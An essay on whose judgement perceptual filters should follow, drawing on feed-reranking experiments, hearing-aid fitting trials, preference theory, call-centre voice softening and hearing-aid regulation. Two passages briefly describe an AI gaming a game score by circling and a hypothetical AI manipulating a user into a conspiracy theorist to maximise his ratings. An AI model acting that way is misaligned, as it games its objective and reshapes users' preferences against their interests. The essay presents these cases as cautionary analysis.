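Switching to a chronological feed changes the whole ranking at once, which makes it hard to tell which part of the ranking matters. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the position of hostile political posts. Their 1,256 participants used X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and counted the post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

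After three days with the ordinary feed, some participants spent a week with these posts pushed far down, while others had extra ones moved up. Each group had its own control group. Participants rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

An earlier version of the article, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals came close to zero, so the true effects could be very small or about twice these estimates. While using the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts were also 5 points out of 100 less angry and nearly 4 points less sad. A survey afterwards found no significant difference in the emotions they associated with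 the past week on social media.

The changes had no statistically significant effect on the time people spent on X or how often they reposted and liked things. However, people in the group with fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46 per cent of what they saw, compared with 0.74 per cent in its control group. A difference of that size would matter to a company that depends on engagement, but the experiment was too small to tell whether it was real.

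About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so they are less likely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But their silence also doesn't show whether they approved, because people can't object to a filter change they don't know about, as with a hearing device that removes a neighbour's greeting. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, stresses that the team removed no posts because it was concerned about censorship. Participants could still find the hostile posts if they scrolled far enough, but putting a post where hardly anyone reaches it is not very different from removing it.

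### Six months with a different feed

A week is too short to show whether people adapt. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) followed people from before the 2024 election until early 2025. It compared the ordinary feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X with five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers. One alternative ranked compassionate, curious and well-reasoned posts higher. Another did this and also ranked insults and outrage lower. The other three each added one type of content: news from reliable outlets, posts that contradicted political stereotypes, or political posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

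Across all five feeds, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. In the United States this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change reversed about two and a half years of growth. The researchers' full index of polarization fell by only 0.027 standard deviations. That result only just passes the usual threshold for significance, and because the study had ten main outcomes, it could well be due to chance. But all five feeds shifted the index in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size, which makes a small real effect more likely.

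People did not report better wellbeing, more empathy with the other side or less support for political violence. They did not know more about the news, even when the researchers added news to their feeds. Their ratings of their experiences on the platforms fell slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations.

This last result came mainly from the feed with extra news and the feed that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that people find bad news and contradiction unpleasant, and that posts from strangers may have displaced posts that people valued. The feed that moved insults down reduced polarization about as much as the one with extra news (0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations), without a significant loss of satisfaction. Choosing a better method may therefore avoid some of the conflict between what users like and what researchers think is good for society.

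People spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a ranking with social aims need not hurt a company's business. But the increase on X does not show that its users were better off, because in Kleinberg's model a longer visit can be worth less to the user.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Use of the platform | Political attitudes | Wellbeing or experience |
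|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | Up to three months | Lower | No detectable change | |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | Seven weeks | Higher | More conservative; no change in polarization | No change in wellbeing |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | Seven weeks | No significant change | No significant change | No change in wellbeing |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | One week | No significant change | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | Less anger and sadness, only while using the feed |
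| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Up to six months | Slightly lower on Facebook and Reddit, higher on X | Party gap 1.5 degrees smaller | No change in wellbeing; experience slightly worse |

The null result for wellbeing deserves some caution. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people's phones still showed the ordinary feeds. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Dropout was similar in all the groups, which helps keep them comparable, but the people who stayed may not be typical.

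Other experiments have had more encouraging results for enjoyment. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* tested, on a live platform, a ranking that gave less weight to politically extreme users. People formed a more accurate idea of how others discuss politics without enjoying the platform any less.

The most direct test of considered preferences would have people use two feeds in turn and then choose one to keep, as the St. Louis participants did with two hearing-aid settings. None of these experiments did that. The ratings in Stray and colleagues' experiment come closest, but each participant rated only one feed and had no chance to compare it knowingly with another.

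### Where the comparison with hearing aids holds

How a feed or hearing aid behaves depends heavily on the signal it learns from. A hearing aid that learns only from comfort ratings will end up with less gain, and a feed that learns from replies and reposts will show more of whatever provokes them, which in politics is often anger. Both outcomes occur even when the machine interprets the signal correctly, because the signal covers only part of what the person cares about.

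Defaults also matter in both cases. In the X experiment, 76 per cent of people had been using the default feed, and participants in the 2017 hearing-aid trial mostly left their aids on the starting setting. Staying with a default requires no decision, so this behaviour is not a measure of satisfaction.

People also adapt to what a filter gives them, which makes their later choices harder to interpret. Hearing-aid users can come to like a new setting even when they understand less with it, and X users who tried the algorithm began following new accounts and kept following them. In both cases, the preferences people reported at the end would partly reflect what they had been given. Any system that changes its users' preferences has this problem.

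### Where it breaks down

Following momentary preferences can cause opposite errors in hearing aids and social media feeds. Extra treble can be unpleasant at first but useful later, so a hearing aid that follows these preferences may amplify too little. A feed that follows them may show too much moreish content, which attracts people at first but which they may later regret. Evidence that wearers can safely choose their own gain therefore doesn't show that people can safely have whatever feed their clicks produce.

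The owner's interests also differ. A hearing-aid company makes most of its money from selling the device and little or nothing from an extra hour of wear, while a platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer. Jason Burton and colleagues suggest in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* that platforms may be reluctant to adopt other algorithms for this reason, and that regulation may be necessary. The results from X suggest that the conflict is not inevitable. But Kleinberg's model implies that profit is not the only cause of a feed's mistakes, since a charity that ran its feed on engagement could make the same ones.

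A wearer's choice of gain also affects few other people, mainly those who have to repeat themselves. A feed affects how its users treat one another, and what they post then appears in other people's feeds. If every user's feed rewarded calmer posts, politicians and journalists might start to write them. Stray and colleagues expect such changes to increase the effect of their rankings. Their experiment could not test this, because nearly everyone posting on the platforms was writing for the ordinary feed. The 2020 Meta experiment had the same limitation, so its null result does not show that a chronological feed for everyone would change nothing.

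It is also harder to defer to users when their choices affect other people. If someone tries two hearing aid settings and prefers the softer one, there is a strong case for letting them have it. Someone who still wants a feed full of attacks on the other party after careful thought may be expressing a considered preference, but the people under attack also have an interest in the result.

Feeds have no agreed target comparable to NAL-NL2. Stray and colleagues aimed to reduce hostility between parties. They say they want to make political conflict more constructive, not eliminate it, but people disagree about which conflicts are constructive and how much hostility an opponent deserves. Some of the narrowing in their experiment came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which some might call independence of mind and others a loss of solidarity. There is no equivalent of the speech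 test for judging whether a feed contains too little news or too much outrage.

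## Whose judgement a perceptual filter should follow

Trials can show how a setting affects speech understanding, comfort or political hostility, but they can't show who should decide when those results conflict. For a hearing aid, the obvious candidates are the audiologist and the wearer. The wearer's judgement can mean what they pick on the spot, what they would choose on reflection, or what they will approve of after a year with the device. Other people may also have a claim, as they do with social media feeds. Economists and AI researchers have argued about all five standards, mostly using examples such as pension plans and chatbots, but much of the argument also applies to filters.

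### Six goals for a machine that serves someone

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow when it serves one person. They can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose a hearing-aid wearer in a noisy restaurant says "louder":

| What the aid follows | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Turn everything up, including the noise |
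| Intentions | Make the companion's voice clearer, because that is what the wearer meant |
| Revealed preferences | Turn the sound down, because the wearer usually does so in restaurants |
| Informed preferences | Use the setting the wearer would choose if they knew what each one gains and loses |
| Interests | Use the setting that is best for the wearer, whether or not they agree |
| Values | Do what the wearer or society thinks right, such as letting a fire alarm through |

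Instructions fail when a machine follows them too literally. Gabriel gives the example of a program that was trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game and went round in circles scoring points without ever finishing the race.

Revealed preferences are inferred from behaviour, but the same behaviour can have many explanations. Someone who turns down their hearing aid at family dinners may find the sound harsh, or may just not want to follow the conversation. Behaviour in common situations is also little help in predicting what people want in rare ones. For example, years of data from restaurants would not show how someone wants to hear a fire alarm.

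Following people's informed preferences avoids some of these errors, but somebody has to decide how to correct their actual choices. Following their interests avoids guessing what they wish for, and Gabriel thinks people broadly agree on the core of well-being, such as health and social relationships. But that agreement is too general to settle which gain setting is best, because a clear conversation and a restful lunch are both good for people.

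Gabriel favours values because moral principles can combine a person's own direction with limits on harm to others. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. The definition is hard to translate into a sound level, for example. For a filter, such principles are more useful for setting limits, like requiring that alarms always come through, than for choosing a setting within those limits.

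### What the expert knows

People cannot perceive some effects of the settings they use, such as the soft speech they miss. *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (Sugden, 2016) discusses a similar case from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge*, in which someone can eat a fatty diet for years without any warning before a heart attack. People learn from mistakes only if they find out about them, and an audiologist with a speech test can detect mistakes that a hearing-aid wearer cannot.

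People may also gain less than they expect from choosing for themselves. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) describes research in which employees compared forecasts of their retirement income from three unlabelled portfolios. One was their own, and the others matched the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20 per cent preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

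The Bose hearing-aid trial had the opposite result. People who had set their own gain tended to prefer it to the audiologist's setting in blind comparisons, probably because they could hear at once whether a setting was comfortable, whereas people take decades to find out whether a pension is good. So the expert's advantage should be greater for effects that people can't easily notice, such as missed speech, than for comfort.

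The main objection to following the expert is that the prescribed target is an average with a built-in ranking of goals. An audiologist knows what an extra 10 dB does to consonants, but not whether a particular client would miss a few of them to have a quieter lunch.

Sunstein's example of satellite navigation in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) suggests how to divide the decision. The driver chooses the destination and the device finds the route. Sunstein calls this paternalism about means, because the device is meant to find a better route than the driver would but doesn't change the destination. NAL-NL2 has a preset goal of making speech understandable at a comfortable loudness. That suits most people who go to a clinic because they can't follow conversations. If a client mainly wants to get through lunch in a loud canteen, the audiologist should aim for that instead of treating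 the preference as an error.

The expert's defenders can reply that an average is still the best guess about a stranger. This is a good reason to start at the target, but it weakens as the audiologist learns more about the client. If a client has worn both settings for a month and still prefers the softer one, other people's average preference adds little to what the audiologist knows.

### What the user picks on the spot

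Only the wearer of a hearing aid can tell how harsh the cutlery sounds to them, or whether the conversation at the next table is a nuisance or something they want to hear. People also have authority over their own perception, which is why nobody has to justify closing their eyes in a bright room. A hearing aid that didn't let its wearer turn it down would be an intrusion, even if the audiologist's setting were better for speech.

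But momentary preferences can depend on things that seem irrelevant. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. The median was $7.12 for students who owned the mug and were asked to sell it, but $3.12 for those choosing between the mug and money. In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. They chose unhealthy snacks more often when deciding late in the afternoon, when most of them would have been hungry, than after lunch. Someone who adjusts a hearing aid in a loud canteen after a tiring morning could similarly misjudge what they will want in the next day's quiet meeting.

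Infante and colleagues stress that such inconsistency does not show which choice is wrong. The results do not establish whether $7.12 is too much for the mug or $3.12 is too little. Similarly, a wearer whose chosen gain varies from day to day is not necessarily making a mistake.

The instability also matters less if the device treats a momentary choice as applying only to that moment. When the wearer turns the volume down in a canteen, the aid should obey without inferring that they want less gain everywhere. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about AI systems that learn a single score for how much a person likes each option. They say such a score can work well for a narrow task like planning a trip, where people know how to weigh cost against comfort, but they expect it to generalise poorly to other contexts.

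This still leaves the problem of untried settings, which is manageable for gain but much worse for a filter that removes sounds entirely.

### What the user would choose on reflection

Whoever designs a device has to choose its default settings, and these influence what people choose. Thaler and Sunstein compare this to running a cafeteria, where the food has to be in some order and customers take more of whatever comes first. They also cite a study in which initial enrolment in a pension plan rose from 49 to 86 per cent when the employer began to enrol people automatically, although anyone could opt out. They argue that a designer who cannot avoid influencing people should influence them for the better while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

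In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted to measure as objectively as possible whether people were better off. By the time of *Nudge*, they aimed to make people better off "as judged by themselves". The later standard is attractive for hearing aids because it lets an audiologist go a little against the wearer's first reaction, but only towards something the wearer would endorse.

Sugden argues that the phrase has two meanings and that *Nudge* switches between them. One meaning is about self-control. At a dinner party, Thaler took away a bowl of cashew nuts that was spoiling everyone's appetite, and the guests thanked him. They had wanted to stop eating even while they ate, so it makes sense to say he helped them by their own standards. A wearer who means to keep using a brighter setting but gives up every evening is in the same position.

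The other meaning is what people would choose with complete information, full attention and perfect self-control. Economists call these hypothetical choices latent preferences. Sugden objects that nobody has shown that people have them. The theory assumes that each person contains a perfectly rational agent, with settled preferences that ordinary psychology distorts, but it gives no independent test of what counts as a distortion. If the order of the food would still affect customers who made no errors, removing their errors would not reveal what they "really" want.

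The man on the fatty diet thinks he eats sensibly, so an expert who steers him away from fat overrules his judgement, however good the reasons. An audiologist does the same by raising the gain for a client who does not know they are missing soft speech. It would be more honest to show the client the speech scores and ask again, so that the client makes the judgement and the audiologist does not have to imagine it.

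In reply, Sunstein sorts the cases into three kinds. Many people know what they want and need only help to get it, like a patient who forgets to take medicine and welcomes a reminder. Others admit to a self-control problem. Sunstein thinks this group is large, because 70 per cent of about 200 people in an online survey agreed that they had some self-control issue.

Sugden (2017), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, answers that admitting to any such issue, however small, is a very low threshold. A better test would be how many people use tools to restrain themselves. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a button that let gamblers temporarily lock their own accounts, and they locked about 3,000 a week. Even if no account was locked twice, that is only about 6 per cent of users in a year. Some people with a problem would avoid the button, so this figure could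 understate the problem as much as the survey overstates it.

Sunstein's remaining cases are harder because the nudge itself creates the preference. Thomas, a seriously ill patient, accepts an operation if the doctor emphasises what he could lose without it, and declines if the doctor emphasises what he could lose by having it. He is content either way. Sunstein concedes that the standard gives no unique answer here, and suggests asking instead which outcome is better for Thomas's welfare or what well-informed people choose. Sugden replies that Thomas may not stay content, because just before surgery he might read a website that presents the risks the other way round. If Thomas's judgement depends on how someone describes the options, it cannot determine which description to use.

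Some philosophers still defend correcting people's preferences. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that this does not need an inner rational agent and relies instead on structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together. Sugden, by contrast, tries to replace the usual welfare economics with a contractarian one, as Collins describes in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*. The contractarian version asks what arrangements people could each agree to instead of what a planner thinks would satisfy them.

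Sugden's criticism is weaker against considered preferences of the kind that hearing-aid trials can measure. In St. Louis, people wore each setting for four weeks and then said which they preferred. They made an actual judgement in known conditions, so nobody had to reconstruct it from a theory of rationality. That judgement may still depend on context, but a hearing aid, unlike surgery, can be adjusted as the context changes. A wearer who prefers the prescribed target at home and a gentler setting in restaurants can switch between them.

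When a designer cannot ask each user, one indirect method Thaler and Sunstein suggest is to choose the default that the fewest people would opt out of. By that test, the app in the South African trial did much better than the audiologists' fitting, which far more people asked to change. The method is a reasonable check on whether a default is tolerable, but a poor check on whether it is good for hearing speech, because people seldom complain about too little sound.

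### What a later self will approve of

If a wearer is glad of the target after a year, that does not settle whether the audiologist was right, because using the hearing aid may have produced the approval. Wearers can adapt to low gain as well as to high. Similarly, users of X kept following accounts that its algorithm had introduced them to.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically. A reward function scores each thing a system might do according to a person's tastes. Most AI training methods assume that these tastes stay fixed, but Carroll and colleagues allow them to change, including in response to the system.

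In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates this at first and scores it -100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later showing +100. Leaving him alone scores zero. Showing him the theories totals zero over two rounds and +100 over three, so a system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives in each round will convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead. Bob will end up pleased, but his approval can't justify what the system did, because the conversion produced it.

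Deferring to the earlier self is not safe either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition would push him into a life he will dislike once he is living it, and keep him there.

A similar conflict can arise over two months with a hearing aid. Suppose a new wearer gives a gentle setting 6 points a month and the prescribed target 4. If they spend the first month on the target, their taste changes, and from then on they give the target 9 and the gentle setting 3. If they spend it on the gentle setting, their taste stays the same. The aid uses one setting for both months:

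| Taste used to score the two months | Gentle setting | Prescribed target |
|---|---|---|
| The original taste | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| The changed taste | 3 + 3 = 6 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| The wearer's taste in each month | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| The wearer's taste at the end | 6 + 6 = 12 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

The early self prefers the gentle setting by 12 to 8, while the later self, who has got used to the target, prefers the target by 18 to 6. Adding up the scores month by month favours the target by 13 to 12, but this assumes that a point means the same to both selves. If the later self gave the target 7 instead of 9, the target's total would be 11 and the gentle setting would win.

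After two months, the wearer would tell an audiologist they were happy with whichever setting the aid had used. Someone who used the gentle setting still has their original taste and prefers that setting, while someone who used the target now prefers the target. A system that maximised approval at the end would choose the target, because approval would be 18 rather than 12, but that difference shows only that the target produces a more enthusiastic wearer.

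We cannot tell from the scores alone which self to trust. Suppose the second option were a filter that removes strangers' voices. The wearer misses the voices in the first month and finds them unbearable afterwards. The scores could be the same, but many people would now side with the early self. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, where changing the story but keeping the mathematics can make the influence seem welcome.

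The two stories differ in how the wearer's taste changed. A wearer may come to like the target because they can now follow what their grandchildren say, a benefit that a speech test could confirm. But a wearer who can no longer stand strangers' voices seems to have lost a tolerance they had before. Some cases are less clear. In Convery and Keidser's trial, people grew to like a new setting somewhat more while their speech scores got worse, so even a sincere change of taste needs checking against something else.

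Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for handling changing tastes, and each one either encourages some undesirable influence or is too cautious. One cautious rule allows the system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every taste the person could come to have. In the hearing-aid example, this rule protects whichever setting is already in place, so whoever chose that setting decides the outcome. If the gentle setting is in place, the rule blocks a switch to the target because the original taste scores the gentle setting 12 and the target 8. If the target is in place, the rule blocks a switch to the gentle setting because the changed taste scores the target 18 and the gentle setting 6.

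*Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws the general conclusion that a system's success in satisfying the preferences people express does not show whether it respects those preferences or has shaped them. If a wearer regrets the target after a year, that is good evidence against it, because the wearer has had every chance to adapt. Later approval is still evidence for the target, but it is weaker, particularly if the wearer has not gone back to the alternative.

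### Standards that depend on the filter's job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond to these problems by rejecting any set of preferences as the target. They argue that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what someone cares about but can be incomplete or out of date. In their view, an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. They think much AI training already works this way, because the people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it.

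For a personal AI assistant, they suggest asking how a good human assistant behaves. A good assistant doesn't assume that someone's wishes in one situation carry over to another. When someone faces a hard choice between goods that are difficult to compare, the assistant explains the options and lets the person decide. The assistant also lets people's values develop without manipulating them, and won't help them harm others.

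A hearing aid that followed this model would not apply a setting learned in a canteen at a funeral. If a wearer preferred a softer sound, it would tell them roughly how much soft speech they would miss, and then provide the softer sound. This approach sensibly draws on expert knowledge while leaving the choice to the user, as a good assistant should.

One objection is that "a good assistant" may be as vague as "values". A company that sells a filter could define the role to suit itself and then claim that the filter meets the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that they cannot give a definitive list and say society will have to decide collectively. Their approach at least makes clear that whose judgement a filter should follow can depend on its role. A hearing aid should mostly serve its wearer, but a filter that an employer installs on someone else's headset has a different job.

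### Softening an angry caller's voice

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user of an AI system or other people as well. A filter for call centres has made the question practical. SoftBank (2024), the Japanese telecoms company, described a system it was developing to protect its staff from abusive customers. The company launched it commercially as SoftVoice on 2 February 2026.

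According to SoftBank (2026), the system analyses features such as the pitch and intensity of the caller's voice and makes aggressive tones calmer before they reach the operator, without changing the words. In the company's tests, the processed voices scored over 30 per cent lower on an index of perceived anger, with no measurable harm to call quality or the time operators took. The index measures how angry a voice sounds, so the result does not show how much less stress the operators felt. The package can also issue automated warnings to abusive callers in three stages.

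Three parties have a stake in this filter, and the employer who buys it is not the one who listens through it. From October 2026, Japan's labour ministry requires companies to take measures to protect front-line staff from harassment by customers. An employer that meets this duty is also entitled to run an efficient call centre, but not to use the filter as a substitute for dealing with complaints. Tech Newsday's *SoftBank plans to cancel out angry customer voices using AI* quotes an online commenter who suggested finding out why so many customers are angry instead of pretending that they are not. A company could use the filter and also look into why customers are angry, but a quieter call centre removes some of the pressure to fix the cause.

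Operators are owed protection from callers who shout, because answering the phone is their job and they can't simply walk away. They are also owed a say in what they hear, because tone carries information they may need. For example, it can show that a customer is losing patience and that a cheerful script will make things worse. Some operators may therefore prefer the full voice, or want it only slightly softened. If the filter exists for the operator's sake, it is hard to see why a manager should choose its strength for everyone. The case for letting users decide is even stronger for operators than for hearing-aid wearers, since operators know the work and get constant practice at it.

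The caller's claim is narrower. Nobody has a right to frighten an employee, and an operator who turned down the volume on a headset would not wrong the person shouting. But callers are entitled to a fair hearing of their complaint. Asia News Network's *Japan’s SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026) also reports that the system leaves their words unchanged, which protects most of this claim but perhaps not all of it, because the meaning of "That's wonderful" can depend entirely on tone. A filter could also misidentify a caller's mood from pitch and intensity, since a frightened person may sound shrill and someone who is hard of hearing may speak loudly without being angry. If softening makes a desperate caller sound merely dissatisfied, the operator may treat the call as less urgent than it is.

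Callers may also deserve to be told about the filter. Someone who raises their voice to show that something is urgent assumes the listener will hear the urgency. If they knew about the filter, they could say that it's urgent instead.

Similar technology can also alter the worker's voice. CORDIS's *The technology making voice calls more cheerful* describes an EU-funded project that tested its tools with more than 2,000 agents at 15 call-centre sites. The tools can make an employee sound more positive to a potential customer, or make the customer's voice easier to understand. Making the employee sound more cheerful needs a different justification from SoftBank's filter, because it influences the customer. The customer may be more inclined to trust or buy from someone whose warmth is partly artificial, and the employee may not want to sound that way.

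Some evidence suggests that people accept voice alteration in principle. In *The shallow of your smile* (Guerouaou, Vaiva and Aucouturier, 2022), 303 people, mostly young, Western and educated, read short descriptions of possible uses and generally found the uses acceptable, especially in therapy. But the cases were imagined, and someone whose own complaint had gone through such a filter might feel differently.

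Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to the people whom a harm affects most directly, partly because they tend to know most about it. In a call centre, operators would then decide how much abuse they should have to hear, while callers' experience would count for more in judging whether complaints still get through. Adding up everyone's preferences equally would work badly, since callers far outnumber operators and most callers never shout.

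The same reasoning limits what people may do with their own filters. A man may use one to mute a talkative stranger on a train, because he doesn't owe the stranger his attention. But he may not mute his own baby at night when nobody else is listening, because the baby depends on him to hear it.

### Children who cannot set their own filter

Adults must also choose what young children hear. A baby with a hearing aid cannot fill in a questionnaire or explain that the treble is too sharp, so the baby's momentary preferences give only rough guidance, and the baby has no considered ones yet. Infante and colleagues describe a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. They point out that the child is not mistaken to want more, because the wish makes sense given every reason the child can understand. The parent openly overrules that wish for the child's good.

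This makes the expert's target easier to defend for a baby than for an adult. Prescribing a formula that puts speech first means ranking goals on the wearer's behalf, but a child who is learning to talk has an unusually strong interest in hearing speech. An adult who already has language loses less by trading some audibility of speech for comfort. The choice between the two main formulas may matter less, since children's early language was similar with either.

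A child's discomfort still counts. If a baby cries or pulls at a hearing aid whenever a door slams, the audiologist learns something the audiogram did not show, and can reduce the gain for loud sounds while keeping soft speech audible. Parents have information too, since they hear the kitchen and the nursery every day. But they also have their own interests, and could use a filter to keep a child quiet or to stop a teenager's feed from showing opinions the family dislikes.

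A filter used from infancy would help form the tastes by which the child later judges it, so waiting for the child's approval doesn't solve the problem. It is better to ask whether the setting leaves the child able to choose differently later. Amplification that makes speech audible does, because a teenager who finds it tiring can turn it down and will already have learned the language. A feed that never showed a child any disagreement would make it harder for them to know what they might want to change.

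Authority can pass to the child gradually. A seven-year-old can say which of two settings makes a teacher easier to follow and can reasonably control the volume, even if an audiologist still sets the rest. Thaler and Sunstein ask whether anyone would object to a primary school that put fruit before desserts, and whether the question is really different for adults. For filters it is different, at least in degree. An adult who has tried both settings and chosen the softer one has made a comparison that the two-year-old could not make, so the audiologist should give that choice more weight.

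## Safeguards against choices that harm the user later

Adults who have tried both settings have a strong claim to decide between them, but many people never try the second one. Others make a good choice in the evening but a different one in the morning, or use a device whose maker profits from the choice that is worse for them. Designers and regulators can respond by forbidding some options, checking that users have thought their choices through, or helping people keep to their earlier decisions.

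### A cap on loudness

The US rule for over-the-counter (OTC) hearing aids, published in eCFR's *Over-the-counter hearing aid controls*, limits an aid's output to 111 dB, or 117 dB while the aid is using compression that responds to the incoming sound. The limit applies even at full volume, so users cannot exceed it by accident.

The cap protects against noise damage, which can build up without the wearer noticing. FDA's *Medical Devices; Ear, Nose, and Throat Devices; Establishing Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* (2022) compares safe exposure to a budget that louder sounds use up faster. The agency borrowed its arithmetic from a workplace guideline, which allows eight hours a day at about 90 dB and halves the time for every 3 dB above that:

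| Sound level | Time that uses up a full day's allowance |
|---|---|
| 90 dB | 8 hours |
| 111 dB | 3 minutes 45 seconds |
| 117 dB | 56 seconds |
| 120 dB | 28 seconds |

The FDA first proposed a limit of 120 dB for hearing aids with compression. It lowered the limit to 117 dB after commenters pointed out that someone who used up the whole exposure allowance in one loud burst would still be wearing the aids for the rest of the day. As the table shows, neither limit is a safe level for continuous listening. The agency expected aids to reach the limit rarely, and it wanted to leave room for brief peaks. It also considered requiring aids to measure weekly exposure, but decided that too little was known about cumulative exposure from hearing aids to set a limit that way.

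This costs users little freedom, since anyone who needs more output can still get a prescription aid, though usually at a higher price.

A cap on output doesn't prevent settings that are too soft. Suppose a voice reaches the hearing aid at 50 dB and the prescribed target calls for 25 dB of gain, but the wearer has chosen 10. The voice comes out at 60 dB instead of 75, and both levels are far below the 111 dB cap. The rule sets no minimum gain, so a wearer can turn the aid down until it adds no amplification.

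Hearing-care associations wanted tighter limits, proposing a 110 dB cap and at most 25 dB of gain, according to a chart from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Grassley opposed any unnecessary restriction on the devices' usefulness, as reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The FDA rejected a gain limit because it could leave some users with too little amplification for soft sounds.

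Some commenters feared that people would choose more amplification than a professional would give them, and the FDA accepted that some do at first. But people who fit their own devices have more often set the gain below the prescribed target than above it. The cap guards against the less common mistake, which is reasonable because noise damage is permanent, while users can later turn up a setting that is too soft.

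The rule also requires warnings about "red flag" conditions that call for a doctor. Itatani and Zavaglia list several, including sudden hearing loss within the past 90 days, hearing loss in only one ear, pain and drainage. Warnings leave buyers free to choose, but they may not work very well. *Prioritizing research on over-the-counter (OTC) hearing aids for age-related hearing loss* (Manchaiah, Swanepoel and Sharma, 2023) describes a trial with 40 people in which conditions such as a build-up of earwax made no difference to the decision to buy. People who shop online may not see the warnings on the box until it arrives. The rule is stricter for hearing-aid software that comes separately from the device, requiring the warnings to appear on the screen before the user pays for the software or starts using it.

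Every over-the-counter hearing aid must have a volume control and a way for the user to customise it, and the package must state the manufacturer's return policy. These requirements protect wearers from the manufacturer's choices as well as their own.

### A floor under speech audibility

A floor would limit how soft the wearer could set the sound, just as the cap limits how loud. The wearer could choose freely as long as the predicted audibility of speech stayed above a set fraction of what the prescribed target would provide. Audibility could be predicted with the Speech Intelligibility Index.

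In a hypothetical case, the target gives a wearer an audibility index of 0.70, and the designer sets the floor at 90 per cent of that, or 0.63. The device does not prompt a wearer who settles at 0.66. A wearer who settles at 0.58 has only 83 per cent of the target's audibility, so the device asks whether they have noticed missing soft voices, or suggests trying more gain for a few days. If they try it and still prefer 0.58, the device keeps that setting and stops prompting them.

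The extra gain can be small. When speech is partly audible in every frequency band, adding 1 dB of gain to every band raises the index by 1/30, or about 0.033. The wearer at 0.58 would need 1.5 dB more to reach the floor and 3.6 dB more to reach the target.

By the same arithmetic, a 90 per cent floor is strict. A cut of 2.1 dB in every band, which many people would barely notice, takes the index from 0.70 to 0.63. If the wearer turned down only the bands that carry 35 per cent of the importance, they could cut 6 dB before reaching the floor. A floor at 80 per cent would double both allowances. Any such figure is a judgement about how much speech a person may give up before being warned, which is a good reason for the device to warn the wearer at the floor rather than block further cuts.

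In a loud canteen the two indices would fall together, so there would be less reason for the device to interrupt. The designer should also run the calculation for a soft voice in a quiet room.

None of the hearing-aid trials described so far used a floor like this, so the evidence for it is indirect. On average, the San Diego listeners' own settings gave 97 per cent of the target's index, so a typical user would seldom see the prompt. A floor is meant for people like the three whose index fell below 0.6. A trial would be needed to find out whether a prompt would have led them to a setting they liked better.

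Setting a floor also requires the wearer's hearing thresholds. An app with a hearing test has them, but a hearing aid with only two control wheels does not. Using the basic index could also result in a recommendation of more treble for people with severe hearing loss who would gain nothing from it, so the model behind NAL-NL2 would be a safer basis for their floor.

### Better questions

A device can learn more about what someone wants by asking after they have had time to try different settings. The aid could use the wearer's own setting on some days and the target on others, and ask each evening how well they had heard. This would make the choice less dependent on first impressions. The St. Louis trial gives some support for this approach, since most people there chose the brighter setting after four weeks with each.

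The wearer should not know which setting is which, because people may favour one they made themselves or one an expert recommended. They should also compare more than once. Someone with no preference at all would pick their own setting at least six times out of ten with a probability of 38 per cent, so six out of ten means little. The probability of eight or more is

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 5.5 per cent

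so eight out of ten is fairly good evidence of a real preference.

Having wearers adjust a hearing aid from more than one starting setting would reveal which of them are content with a range of gain. For someone who accepts anything from 15 to 23 dB at high pitches, the device could then use 23 dB, which makes more speech audible, without reducing their comfort or overruling their choice.

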